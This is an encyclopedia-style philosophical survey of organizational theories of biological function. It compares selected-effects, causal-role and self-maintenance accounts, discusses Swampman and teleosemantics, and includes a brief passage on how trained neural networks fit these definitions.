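# Organizational Theories of Function: Self-Maintenance, Representation and Trained Networks

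## Function, malfunction and the appeal to history

In the sense that interests philosophers of biology, the function of a part of a living thing is what it is there to do, as opposed to what it merely happens to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, and nearly everyone agrees that the pumping is its function and the noise is not. The same contractions cause both, so a list of the heart's effects cannot distinguish its function from a by-product, and the debate over functions is largely about what does. Some philosophers look to the past, to what earlier hearts did for the animals that had them. Others look at what a heart contributes to the body now. Organizational theories, which were developed in response to problems with these older theories, also start from the present, but they hold that a part has its function because it helps to maintain the system that in turn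 maintains the part.

### What a theory of function has to do

Philosophers ask three things of a theory of function, though not all of them accept all three.

Saying that hearts are for pumping seems to explain why there are hearts at all. Garson, who defends one of the history-based theories, gives the example of zebra stripes. When biologists say that the function of the stripes is to deter biting flies, they often mean to explain why zebras have stripes. This seems odd, because deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and effects come after their causes. The explanatory side of function talk is usually called "teleological", from the Greek for an end or goal.

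A function also sets a norm, a standard by which a part's activity counts as success or failure. A heart in cardiac arrest has stopped pumping, but it should still be pumping, so a cardiologist describes it as failing rather than doing something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that writers in this field usually use "should" to mean only that a part can have a function without performing it or even being able to, and that this implies no duty or value. Its example is a man whose damaged pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin, although that is the gland's function. Such cases call for a distinction between a type, which is a kind of part (the human pineal gland), and a token, which is a single instance (this man's gland). The token is what malfunctions, and it is hard to explain where it gets its standard, if not from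 anything it can now do.

A theory also has to distinguish functions from lucky benefits, so "function" cannot just mean "useful effect". The noise of the heart is sometimes very useful, since a doctor with a stethoscope can hear a leaking valve and save the patient's life, but nobody concludes that hearts are for being listened to. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gives a more fanciful example, in which an insect's camouflage saves it without hiding it, by so delighting a child that the child's laughter scares off a hungry bird.

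### Wright's loop and the selected-effects account

The modern debate starts from Larry Wright's 1973 article, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, reads much of the literature of the next twenty years as a refinement of Wright's idea. On Wright's definition, the function of X is Z just in case (1) X is there because it does Z, and (2) Z is a consequence of X's being there. In the stock example, hearts are there because they pump, and the pumping results from their being there. The noise hearts make satisfies (2) but not (1), so the definition correctly rules it out as a function.

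It also counts too many things as functions. Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 with the example of a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine and passes out from the fumes before he can mend it. The break is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there, but letting out gas is hardly the function of the break.

Wright's "because" raises a further puzzle. An individual heart starts pumping only after it has formed, so its pumping cannot explain how it came to exist. The pumping can help explain why the heart is still there an hour later, a point organizational theorists emphasize. Selected-effects theorists avoid the circularity by moving from tokens, such as this individual heart, to types. On their account, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier parts of its kind. Ancestral hearts pumped, and animals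 whose hearts pumped better left more offspring, which is why there are hearts today, including this one.

Karen Neander's 1991 version states this for physiology. An organ's function is whatever past items of its type did that increased their bearers' inclusive fitness (roughly, their success in passing on genes, through relatives as well as offspring) and so led natural selection to favour the genotype behind the organ. Later versions count only recent selection, so they don't imply that penguins' flippers are for flying just because they descend from limbs that selection once shaped for flight.

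Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a broader definition, meant to cover words, customs and tools as well as organs. Very roughly, an item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and exists because they did F. An item can also have F as what Millikan calls a "derived" function, if a device that has F as its own function normally achieves F by producing items like this one. Something new can therefore have a function. A chameleon on a branch may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before, and the shade still has the function of matching the branch, because the function of the colour-changing mechanism is to match the background.

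This strong theory meets all three demands. It explains why the part is there. It allows for broken parts because, as Garson puts it, a trait's history determines which function it has, while its present dispositions determine whether it can perform that function. It also explains why making the sounds heard through a stethoscope is not a function of the heart, since hearts were not selected for being audible.

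One early objection was that William Harvey knew what the heart was for more than two centuries before anyone had a theory of natural selection. Millikan answers that she is offering a theoretical definition, not analysing what speakers have in mind when they talk about functions. Such a definition, like the chemist's definition of gold as the element with atomic number 79, can be correct even if most people who use the word have never heard of it. This seems a fair answer. A harder problem is that, on the selected-effects account, neither the heart's present state nor what it now does for its owner makes pumping its function.

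### Accounts that look to the present

Cummins (1975) argues in *Functional Analysis* that a part's function can explain its presence only in artefacts, where the maker's reason for putting the part there is among the causes. What hearts do is, in his view, causally irrelevant to why vertebrates have them. He imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building and lodged in a floor mosaic, where local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. Its function is now to tell the time, but it is not there because it tells the time.

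For Cummins, functions explain how a larger system manages to do something. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker and machine can do some simpler task and the tasks follow one another in the right order. A worker's function on the line is whichever of his many abilities the explanation cites. On this causal-role account, a part *x* has the function of doing F in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of *s*'s capacity to do G, just in case *x* can do F in *s* and the analysis adequately explains the capacity to do G partly by citing *x*'s capacity to do F. The heart's function is to pump, relative to the body's capacity to transport oxygen and wastes. Cummins recognizes that somebody could also analyse the circulatory system's capacity to make a throbbing sound, and that the heart's function would then be to make that sound. He replies that this analysis has almost no explanatory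 interest, because the heart's capacity is hardly simpler than the capacity it explains, or different in kind from it, and the organization of the parts explains almost nothing. He admits that these are matters of degree.

Millikan's objection targets the requirement that *x* can do F. A diseased heart may be unable to pump. On Cummins's definition, pumping is then not its function, so its inability to pump is not a malfunction. She adds that clouds would have the function of making rain, relative to an analysis of the water cycle, even though clouds have no purpose. Some defenders of the causal-role account accept the first consequence and argue, as Davies does, that biology does not need a notion of malfunction. Others count a part as malfunctioning when its behaviour is statistically abnormal.

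Boorse and others tried to narrow the range of eligible systems. On the goal-contribution account, a part's function is its contribution to a goal of the whole system, and an organism's goals are to survive and reproduce. To keep minds and intentions out of the definition, these theorists take their notion of a goal from cybernetics, the mid-century study of self-correcting machines. Roughly, a system has a state as its goal if it tends to return to that state when disturbed. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, collect the objections. The cybernetic test attributes goals to physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium, such as a marble that returns to the bottom of a bowl when pushed. It also doesn't distinguish a function from an accidental contribution to the same goal. Boorse responds that this distinction is vague anyway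 and depends on how often or how consistently the part makes the contribution. His response is hard to reconcile with the fact, which Papineau mentions for another purpose, that almost all sperm die without fertilizing an egg even though fertilizing an egg is their function.

Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, describe their own theory, the propensity account, as a cousin of the goal theories. A part has a function when it gives its owner a propensity to survive, that is, a standing disposition as opposed to one fortunate outcome. The point of talking about propensities is to exclude flukes like the insect and the laughing child. Peter McLaughlin's objection, which Mossio and colleagues endorse, is that it does not exclude enough. For any effect of a part one can describe a possible situation, even within the animal's natural habitat, in which that effect would help a little. Each such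 situation gives the part some small propensity to aid survival, and every part ends up with an indefinitely long list of functions. (The noise of the heart, where there are doctors about, is arguably on the list.)

### The accidental double

Despite these problems, many philosophers still want a theory of function that ignores the past, largely because of a thought experiment. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and a molecule-for-molecule replica of him assembles by coincidence from the materials there. The replica, Swampman, walks off, and Davidson's friends mistake it for him. It has no parents, and none of its parts were produced by copying anything.

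Swampman, an accidental double of a person, has a heart that pumps blood, but on the selected-effects account pumping is not its function. Millikan, who had been using her own examples of accidental doubles since 1984, fully accepts this consequence. On her view, if such a double of you appeared in the next chair, circulating blood would not be a function of its heart, its eyes would not be for finding its way around, and even its scratching of an itch would have no function.

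She answers readers who find this absurd by comparing the double to fool's gold. Many competent speakers have mistaken fool's gold for gold, and many would likewise think the double's heart had a purpose. Intricate organization that serves survival is an excellent sign of function, just as red litmus paper is an excellent sign of acid, but it is not what makes something a function, any more than turning litmus paper red is what makes something an acid. She adds that nothing as complex as your double has ever existed without the right history, so the sign has not yet misled anyone.

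The reply is coherent but weaker than it seems. If intricate, self-preserving organization and a history of selection always occur together in the real world, then real cases cannot show which is the underlying nature of function and which is the sign of it. A critic can reverse the analogy, so that present organization corresponds to the gold and a history of selection to the sign of it.

There are reasons to attribute functions to Swampman's parts. A surgeon who operated on him would need everything she knows about hearts, and all of it would apply. She would call a blocked artery a fault, and Swampman would die of it exactly as Davidson would. On the selected-effects account, calling it a fault would be false, because his artery has no function and so cannot fail to perform one. The causal-role, goal-contribution and propensity accounts all allow Swampman's parts to have functions, but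 each has trouble with broken parts, lucky effects or both. Mossio and colleagues proposed the organizational account to derive both the norm for a part and the explanation of why it is there from what the system is doing now.

### From function to content

Much of the interest in Swampman concerns its mind. A representation can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate, because it has content, which is what it represents the world as being like. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that derive content from functions, usually selected effects. These theories are attractive because functions leave room for error. If a state simply represented whatever caused it, and a small fox at dusk set off the state that cats normally set off, the state would mean "cat or small fox", and nobody could ever be wrong. The usual example is the frog, which darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things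 when some state of its visual system triggers the snap. Papineau asks what the prey-catching system is for, which is catching flying insects, and then what has to be the case for the snap to achieve that. An insect has to be there, and that condition is the state's content. If a dark pellet flies past, the frog will snap at it too, and the state is then false even though nothing inside the frog is broken.

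Teleosemanticists disagree about the details. For Millikan the frog's state means that there is frog food present. Neander holds that the frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so, and the content is only that something small, dark and moving is there. On her view the healthy frog makes no mistake about the pellet. A frog with a damaged thalamus that lunges at the experimenter's hand does misrepresent. (Mark Bickhard, who built a theory of representation on self-maintenance, ties the frog's state to what the frog can do next.)

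Standard selected-effects theories all imply that Swampman has no functions, and therefore no content and no beliefs, even while it talks philosophy with Davidson's colleagues. Many people find this harder to accept than the conclusion that its heart has no function, partly because it is hard to grant Swampman a sensation of red without granting that something seems red to it, which already looks like content. Papineau responds by treating teleosemantics as a claim about what constitutes representation in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. He concedes that the theory would be false if one did turn up.

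### Trained networks

A less fanciful case of intricate machinery that did not grow from an organism's genes is the trained artificial neural network, the kind of system behind current language models and image classifiers. The network takes in numbers that encode an input, such as the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence, and processes them in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum and passes the outcome on. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is useless at first. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the output falls short of the desired one. For a language model, the loss typically reflects how little probability the network assigned to the word that actually came next. The gradient, computed using calculus, gives the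 rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and the optimization procedure moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version the update is $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $w$ is a weight, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ a small step size. Engineers repeat this update on very large collections of examples and then usually freeze the weights, after which they stay the same however good or bad the network's outputs are. The people who run the data centre supply the electricity and replacement chips.

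## Self-maintenance as a source of norms

Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, set out to use functions to explain how a state of a system can be about something. He therefore could not define a function as whichever effect an investigator chooses to look at, because singling out an effect already involves representing it, and the explanation would be circular. Nor could he rely on an arbitrary criterion that a system meets independently of any investigator, because if meeting the criterion changes nothing, it is irrelevant to how the world works. He needed a standard of success that belongs to the system itself and makes a difference to what happens. He proposed the system's own continued existence, and later developed the idea with the philosopher Wayne Christensen.

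### Flames, rocks and cells

Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, distinguishes two ways in which a thing can last. An atom stays as it is unless something hits it hard enough to break it up, and it can last for billions of years sealed off from its surroundings. Other things last only while energy or matter flows through them. Physicists describe these as far from equilibrium. Equilibrium is the state, with no flows left, that an isolated system eventually reaches. One of Bickhard's examples is a vat of reacting chemicals that pumps keep supplied from outside. If the pumps stop, the chemicals remain but the pattern of reactions dies away.

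The vat does nothing to keep the pumps running, whereas a candle flame helps to keep itself burning. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and turns to vapour as it gets hotter. The vapour burns, releasing heat that keeps the flame hot enough to continue. Hot gas also rises from the flame, carrying off waste products, and fresh air flows in, bringing oxygen. Each of these effects maintains a condition that the flame needs a moment later. The flame is therefore a self-maintaining system (Bickhard's word is "self-maintenant"), although it isn't self-sufficient, since somebody had to make the candle. On Bickhard's definition, an effect serves a function for such a system when it helps to keep the system in its far-from-equilibrium state, so drawing in air serves a function for the flame, but lighting the room doesn't because it doesn't help the flame to keep burning.

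Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002), contrast living cells with rocks. A rock holds together because its molecules form a stable lattice, which needs no further activity to maintain it once the magma has cooled. A chipped rock doesn't repair itself, and a rock split in two becomes two smaller rocks that hold together in the same way. A cell has to work to take in energy and to repair itself. The processes that hold it together are part of the cell and have to keep running. Cutting a cell in two at an arbitrary place usually stops these processes, and the pieces break down into their chemical constituents instead of becoming two cells.

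Christensen and Bickhard call a system like the cell "autonomous" because it interacts with its surroundings as a single unit and its own work produces at least some of the conditions that hold it together. They also apply the word to multicellular organisms, cities, and species, which hold together through reproduction. A weaker case is the howl of a public-address system whose microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. The howl helps sustain itself, but the amplifier does almost all the work, whereas a cell has its own machinery for converting energy into usable forms and responding flexibly to disturbances.

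A candle flame cannot do anything different when its wax runs out. Bickhard contrasts it with an example from the psychologist Donald Campbell, a bacterium that keeps swimming when it is heading towards more sugar, and tumbles when it is heading towards less, which turns it in a new direction. Swimming helps to keep the bacterium alive in the first situation but not in the second. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium remains self-maintaining by changing what it does when conditions change. To do this, it has to register which way the sugar gradient runs and switch activities. Bickhard explains in *Function, Anticipation, Representation* that both tasks need machinery that stays effectively fixed during the switching. This machinery gives the system distinct parts, and the rest of the system can come to depend on what each part does.

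Much of this has precedents. In 1790 Kant described an organism as a thing whose parts are both means and ends, and both causes and effects, of one another, but he doubted that anyone could explain such a thing mechanically. Jean Piaget argued in 1967 that an organism is open to exchanges with its surroundings but must also be closed, in the sense that its processes form a cycle. A few years later the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced autopoiesis, or self-production, the idea that a living thing is a network of processes that continually produces its own components. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recounts that they at first called such systems purposeless and held that purposes exist only in an observer's description, but that Varela later accepted that purposes are real, in a posthumous article written with Andreas Weber. The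 theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, whose work influenced Christensen, described organisms as closed to efficient causation, meaning roughly that whatever does the producing in an organism is itself a product of the organism. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, argue that this kind of circular organization is the most coherent way to understand the many notions of closure that biologists and cyberneticists have proposed.

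### Serving a function and having one

On the selected-effects account, having a function is more basic than serving one. A kidney has the function of filtering blood because of what earlier kidneys did, and it serves that function when it filters blood. Bickhard treats serving a function as more basic. On his account, something serves a function when it currently helps a self-maintaining system maintain itself, even if nothing has that function. Serving a function is always relative to a system. A parasite's heart, for example, serves a function for the parasite but harms the host.

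Bickhard then explains what it is for a part to have a function in terms of what other processes need from it. The body can distribute food and oxygen only if blood is circulating, and blood circulates only if something in the heart's position pumps it. Bickhard says that the other processes "presuppose" the pumping, meaning only that they cannot succeed without it. A part has a function when the rest of the system presupposes, in this sense, that the part will serve it. A heart that has stopped can therefore still have the function of pumping, because the rest of the body still needs something in that place to pump. Christensen and Bickhard had earlier set aside the question of what gives a part its function, for lack of space. They thought that a part's history only partly determines which functions it has, and one of their footnotes already suggests that a part has a function when crucial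 processes presuppose its presence.

Christensen and Bickhard had a practical reason for starting with service. Passengers who sit still on a long flight can develop blood clots in their legs, because circulation in the limbs depends on movement as well as on the heart. It is unclear whether the calf muscles are *for* pumping blood, but they certainly help. Christensen and Bickhard think physiology is full of such cases. Acetylcholine makes skeletal muscle contract but makes the heart beat more slowly and weakly, and testosterone switches on different genes in different kinds of cell. They argue that if one of testosterone's many effects disappeared, the body would probably go on producing the hormone as before. That effect, though useful, may therefore have made no difference to selection.

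This is a real difficulty for anyone trying to reconstruct a history of selection, but it is less damaging than they suggest. The selected-effects account requires only that the effect in question was one reason selection favoured the part, and selection could have favoured a hormone for twenty effects at once. They often write as if the account also required selection to have *optimized* a part for each of its functions.

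Starting with what it is to serve a function also gives the theory an advantage over the causal-role account. Cummins lets the investigator choose which capacity to analyse, while Christensen and Bickhard use the system's maintenance as the standard and count as functions only the effects that other processes depend on. The heart adds to the body's weight, but that is not a function, because no other process needs the extra weight.

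The same definition wrongly counts lucky benefits as serving a function. If a doctor hears a leaking heart valve and saves the patient, the heart's noise has helped keep the patient alive, so by the definition it has served a function. Bickhard could reply that the heart still does not *have* the function of making noise, since the body's other processes don't depend on anyone hearing it. But he would then have to specify how regular the dependence must be for the heart to have that function. In *The interactivist model*, he mentions accidental contributions as a challenge but leaves the problem for another work. Mossio and colleagues later set explicit conditions for having a function.

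### Are historical functions causally idle?

Bickhard gives two arguments meant to show that the selected-effects account fails on its own terms, whether or not his alternative is right. The first concerns a lion that comes together by chance and is molecule for molecule identical to a lion in the zoo. The lion is an accidental double, like Swampman, but Bickhard uses it to make a point about causation.

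1. Only the present state of things has effects. The past makes a difference to what happens next only through what it has left behind in the present.
2. The two lions have exactly the same present state, so their organs have the same causal powers.
3. On the selected-effects account, the zoo lion's organs have functions and the accidental lion's organs do not.
4. On that account, then, having a function makes no difference to what an organ does.
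5. An account that makes functions part of the natural world has to give them causal consequences.

Bickhard concludes that the selected-effects account does not make functions part of the natural world. One of his examples comes from ordinary evolution. Early in an organ's evolution, what it does is useful, but there has not yet been enough selection for it to have a function. Some generations later, the organ does the same useful thing and has a function. Gaining the function makes no difference to how the organ works.

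Selected-effects theorists can accept that functions, as they define them, are not among an organ's present causal powers. Millikan is already committed to something similar, since she denies functions to accidental doubles that behave just like the originals. But these theorists should reject the demand that functions have causal consequences of their own. A perfect forgery can be spent just like a genuine banknote, which is genuine because of where it came from. Similarly, a mark on the skin is a scar only if there was once a wound. Banknotes and scars are legitimate parts of the natural world, even though examining their present state could not settle what they are.

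Historical facts can also explain things without being present causes. If zebras have stripes because the stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies, then that deterrence was a cause, and citing it explains why there are striped zebras now. Christensen and Bickhard anticipate this reply. They accept distant causes, which many sciences cite, but object to the idea that a function *consists* in having a certain history, because such a function has no consequences even if the events in its history did. That is correct, but it only restates the conclusion that historical functions are causally idle and gives no reason to think that functions must be anything else.

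The argument is stronger when a function is meant to explain what is happening now. Christensen and Bickhard, in *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, a variant of the same paper, insist that dysfunction is a causal matter and that a part's history cannot address it. A selected-effects theorist can answer with Garson's distinction between a part's history and its present dispositions. On this view, the patient dies because the blood has stopped moving, and history is relevant only to classifying this as a failure. The answer is consistent, but it makes functions unnecessary for explaining how a body works or why it stops working. Content raises the same problem. If the content of a belief consists in historical functions, an exact double without the history would act in the same way without the content, and it is hard to see how what people believe could help to cause what they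 do. The argument matters most to Bickhard here, because he wanted functions for a theory of representation.

### Was usefulness there before selection?

The other argument, which appears in Christensen and Bickhard, concerns the origin of norms.

1. Selection favours a new variant only if what the variant does is useful to the organism.
2. It has to be useful from the beginning, before there is any history of selection for it.
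3. To call something useful is to say that it is good in some way, which is to apply a norm.
4. Selection therefore depends on a norm that selection did not create.

If this is right, the selected-effects account cannot be the basic account of norms, because it assumes what it was supposed to explain. *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* contains a related regress argument. If systems today have functions because of the functions of earlier systems, there must have been a first system with functions, and the theory has to explain where that system's functions came from.

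The regress is easy to stop because, on the selected-effects account, a part's function depends on what earlier parts did, and they didn't need functions in order to do it. Customs likewise begin with a performance that is not yet customary.

Selected-effects theorists can answer the usefulness argument by denying that selection depends on any norm. A variant spreads when animals that have it leave more offspring than animals that lack it, and "useful" may mean only that a trait raises fitness in this numerical sense. Waves similarly sort the pebbles on a beach by size without benefiting any of them. Christensen and Bickhard cannot insist that "useful" here means contributing to the organism's self-maintenance, since selection can favour a trait that shortens an animal's life if it leads to enough additional offspring.

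This reply blocks the argument, but it leaves the selected-effects theorist to explain where the norm comes from. Suppose that when an ancestral heart first moved blood better than its rivals, this was only a fact about numbers of offspring. The theorist holds that hearts a million generations later are *supposed* to pump, though the generations in between added only more facts of the same kind. The theorist can reasonably answer that these facts together explain why there are hearts, and that being supposed to pump amounts to nothing more. But this answer allows a norm to consist entirely of facts that are not norms, and Bickhard can then claim the same for facts about what keeps a system in existence.

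### From persistence to norm

A flame goes out unless air reaches it, and a cell dies unless it repairs itself. It is not obvious why these facts should amount to a norm, so that drawing in air or repairing a membrane counts as success and not doing so counts as failure.

Christensen and Bickhard imagine a system of three processes, A, B and C, each of which needs the output of the other two. In suitable surroundings, A can operate only while B stays within some range $B_v$ and C within some range $C_v$, and similar limits hold for B and C. The heart and the body's cells depend on each other in this way, since the cells need the blood that the heart pumps and the heart needs the energy that its own cells release. Christensen and Bickhard identify norms with these limits. The whole organization survives as long as each process stays within its limits and breaks down otherwise.

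Defining norms by self-maintenance may look circular, because self-maintenance seems to be a kind of success already. Organizational theorists reply that self-maintenance combines two physical conditions, each of which can occur without the other. Rocks hold together without doing any work to stay that way, and many processes do work that does not help to hold them together. This reply answers the charge of circularity, but it makes the original question more pressing, because neither condition is a norm and the theorists still have to explain how the two together produce one.

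Bickhard discusses the objection, usually credited to Hume, that no "ought" follows from an "is". In the version he considers, any new term in an argument's conclusion must have a definition in terms of the premises, so replacing the term with its definition turns the conclusion back into a statement of fact. Bickhard objects that some definitions do not allow this replacement. Hilbert's axioms for geometry define "point" and "line" only through the relations between points and lines, so they provide no phrase to replace "point". If he is right, one argument that norms cannot arise from facts is unsound. That would not show that norms do arise from facts about persistence, and Bickhard claims only to have removed a barrier.

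His positive case rests on the difference between an atom, which remains an atom when isolated, and a flame or cell, which ceases to exist. Something has to happen for a flame or cell to continue, and whether it happens makes a difference to the rest of the world. He adds in a footnote that stability is not itself normative, and that contributions are functional only relative to it. The norm is thus conditional, in that air has to reach a flame if the flame is to continue.

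Conditionals like this are common. If a car is to rust, water has to reach the steel, but water that doesn't reach the steel has not failed at anything. Self-maintenance gives persistence a better claim than rusting to be a standard, because the flame's activity helps the flame persist and would stop if the flame did not persist, whereas the water does not depend on the rust. An investigator who judges the flow of air by whether it keeps the flame alight is therefore following a real dependence.

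It is still unclear whether the flame has any standard at all. *Living systems* begins with the observation that we don't describe a candle flame as consuming wax to preserve itself. The flame is also an odd example of self-preservation, since it burns up the wax it depends on. García-Valdecasas argues that this is typical, because self-organizing processes tend to maximize the flow of energy or matter through them and so undermine the conditions they need.

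He objects mainly that theories of this family do not identify a beneficiary. He considers a set of molecules in which A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The set keeps producing more of its members, but the new molecules are not the old ones, and he regards the "set" as a mere abstraction. He argues that there is no real purpose without a beneficiary. He is criticizing Varela and later organizational theorists, whose view he traces partly to Christensen and Bickhard. He thinks that a living individual also needs a higher-order constraint that keeps the whole network from dissolving.

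The complaint is fair if self-maintenance is supposed to explain what is *good* for a system. Lasting longer is good for a thing only if the thing has a good of its own, and thermodynamics does not show that it does. A higher-order constraint probably would not help, since one can also ask why it is good that the network does not dissolve. But a theory of function may need much less, since saying that a part "should" do something usually does not imply that doing it is good. The theory needs a standard that a part can fail to meet and that does not depend on an investigator's choice, and self-maintenance can provide one.

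A standard this minimal applies to flames as well as cells, and Bickhard accepts that processes in a flame serve functions. The bacterium's behavior comes closer to what people ordinarily mean by meeting a standard, because it detects that the sugar is falling and changes course. A thermostat also detects and corrects deviations, but it will still exist if the room stays cold, whereas a bacterium that never corrected its course might soon starve.

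## Closure and the organizational definition of function

Bickhard accepts that drawing in air serves a function for a candle flame. Mossio and colleagues agree that the flame helps to maintain itself and that this gives it a standard of success, but they deny that anything in a flame has a function. On their 2009 definition, a type of trait T has a function in a self-maintaining system S, whose organization is O, if and only if three conditions hold:

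- C1. T contributes to the maintenance of O.
- C2. O exerts constraints on the processes that produce and maintain T.
- C3. S is organizationally differentiated, which means that it produces distinct parts, each of which contributes to its maintenance in a different way.

A constraint is a structure that channels a process while staying unchanged, as blood vessels channel blood. When C1 and C2 both hold, T's activity helps maintain the organization that maintains T. Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence "closure".

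The heart meets all three conditions. Its pumping carries nutrients to the body's cells, removes their waste, and steadies the body's temperature and acidity (C1). The body grows the heart and keeps its muscle alive (C2). The body also produces lungs, kidneys and many other structures that contribute to its maintenance in other ways (C3). Oxygen, food and gravity also help to keep an animal going, but they fail C2 because the animal doesn't produce them, so its organization doesn't explain why they exist. Mossio and colleagues call such things useful rather than functional.

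### Why flames and heated liquids fail

C3 excludes flames and Bénard cells. Bénard cells form when a thin layer of liquid is heated from below and the temperature difference between its bottom and top becomes large enough. The liquid divides into hexagonal cells, and the molecules in each cell circulate together, in the opposite direction to those in neighbouring cells. The molecules' motion creates this pattern, and the pattern determines which way each molecule turns, so the two sustain each other as long as the heat stays on. Mossio and colleagues count this as closure, but the liquid produces only one kind of structure, so there are no distinct contributions.

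A flame contains many kinds of molecule, and its heat has several useful effects, but its reactions all combine to produce a single structure, the flame itself. Differentiation therefore requires more than a variety of ingredients. Mossio and colleagues illustrate differentiation with a chemical catalyst that only makes copies of itself. Nothing in this system has a function. If some of the copies start producing a different molecule, which forms a membrane that keeps the raw materials concentrated, the system produces two structures that help maintain it in different ways, and both have functions.

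Mossio and colleagues think that closure alone already provides a norm, but they add C3 because giving a part a function means distinguishing what it does from what other parts do. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, accept that a flame could therefore have a goal, its own continuation, even though its parts have no functions. They leave open whether it does, because researchers disagree about whether such patterns contribute to their own existence. Anderson and Stein, among others, hold that outside conditions are enough to determine them. C3 is a reasonable restriction on the word "function", but it doesn't address doubts about whether a flame has a standard of success.

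### Functions that a body can do without

Mossio and colleagues apply C1 to an individual's present regime of self-maintenance. A regime is one of the specific ways a member of a class, such as human beings, can keep itself going while remaining a member of that class. A part has a function if the individual's present regime depends on it, even if the individual could switch to another regime. A sighted person's eyes therefore have a function, but because blind people survive, eyes would have none if C1 meant that the system would die without T.

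Every human regime needs circulating blood, so pumping is indispensable as well as functional. A person can live without sight, but a sighted person finds food and moves about in ways that depend on her eyes turning light into nerve signals. If her eyes fail, she has to find other ways to do these things, and so changes regime. A change of regime can also be purely physical, as when one part of the brain takes over a capacity from another.

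Regimes also differ in complexity. A part's primary function is its contribution in the most basic regime that produces and maintains it, and a secondary function is its contribution in a more complex regime. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, but it may have the secondary function of holding up glasses where people wear them. Mossio and colleagues allow that the noise of the heart may have a secondary function where doctors listen to it, because a regime that includes medicine also helps keep the heart going. They add that it doesn't matter how often a contribution occurs.

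This concession is surprising because nearly everyone in the debate uses the noise of the heart as an example of something that is *not* a function. In this case, the distinction between functions and lucky benefits becomes one between primary and secondary functions. Mossio and colleagues acknowledge that which regime counts as basic depends on how one delimits the class of systems and its environment. They reply that the distinction is not arbitrary once the environment is specified. Their account leaves the investigator less freedom than Cummins's does, but more than Bickhard wanted.

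Primary functions will usually coincide with selected effects, since the more basic regimes are probably older (breathing through noses, for example, long predates wearing glasses). The two accounts differ when a part's contribution is too recent for selection to have acted on it, because the part then has a function only on the organizational account. They also differ when a part has become useless. On the simplest selected-effects account, it still has its old function, whereas Mossio and colleagues say only that it *had* one.

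### From circles to constraints

Causal cycles are common in nature. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes and seas, and water evaporating from these forms clouds that produce more rain. Michael Ruse used this example to argue that circular causation is not enough for functions, but Georg Toepfer has since accepted that such cycles are teleological. The 2009 reply was that the water cycle isn't differentiated. This is hard to believe, because clouds and rivers are distinct structures that the cycle produces.

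Mossio and Bich have a better answer. In the water cycle, each stage turns into the next, and the ground, which the cycle does not produce, determines where the water flows. A river digs its own bed, but the cycle would continue if it didn't. In an organism, by contrast, the structures that channel the processes are made by processes that other such structures channel.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, turn this contrast into a definition, which Moreno and Mossio also develop in a book of the same year. Take a process that turns A into B. A structure C is a constraint on this process, at a time scale $\tau$, if and only if

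1. at $\tau$, C makes a difference to how the process produces B, and
2. the features of C that make this difference remain the same through the process, at the same scale $\tau$.

The time scale is roughly how long the process takes. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, changes briefly when it binds the reacting molecules but returns to its original state when it releases the product. It is therefore a constraint at the time scale of the reaction, but not over longer periods, because it decays. The reacting molecules are not constraints, since the reaction consumes them.

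A constraint affects a process through its arrangement, without supplying energy or matter. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, argue more generally that related components can together have causal powers that do not reduce to those of the components. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart fits this account of constraints even though it gives kinetic energy to the blood, because that energy comes from chemicals in the heart muscle, and these chemicals are part of the process. The constraint is the heart's architecture, including its shape, fibres and electrical conduction system, which directs the energy into moving blood and is nearly unchanged after each beat.

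This works for the heart but is awkward for parts that help by being used up. The body draws on its fat reserves by burning them, so the fat that burns is not a constraint on the burning. Montévil and Mossio discuss a related case, ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell. A reaction powered by ATP consumes it, but they count ATP as a constraint on the *transfer* of energy from one reaction to another, because it is back in its original state once the transfer is complete. Burnt fat is not restored in this way, but they could attribute the function to the tissue that stores and releases the fat.

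One constraint depends on another when the second channels a process that produces or repairs the features that let the first do its work. Enzymes, for example, depend on messenger RNA, which sets the order of a protein's building blocks, and on ribosomes, which assemble those blocks. Messenger RNA and ribosomes both act on the assembly and remain intact afterwards. A dependence is direct if no later process has to contribute to the feature. The number of enzyme molecules depends directly on messenger RNA, but their working shape depends on it only indirectly, because other proteins act on a new enzyme before it takes its final shape.

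A set of constraints is closed when

1. each constraint in it depends directly on at least one other in the set,
2. at least one other constraint in the set depends on it, directly or indirectly, and
3. the set cannot be divided into two closed sets.

Montévil and Mossio define performing a function as exerting a constraint that belongs to such a set. The constraint depends on others in the set, which corresponds to the older C2, and others depend on it, which corresponds to C1. C3 is no longer needed as a separate condition because closure now requires several constraints that maintain one another. A flame produces at most one constraint, so it no longer counts as closed.

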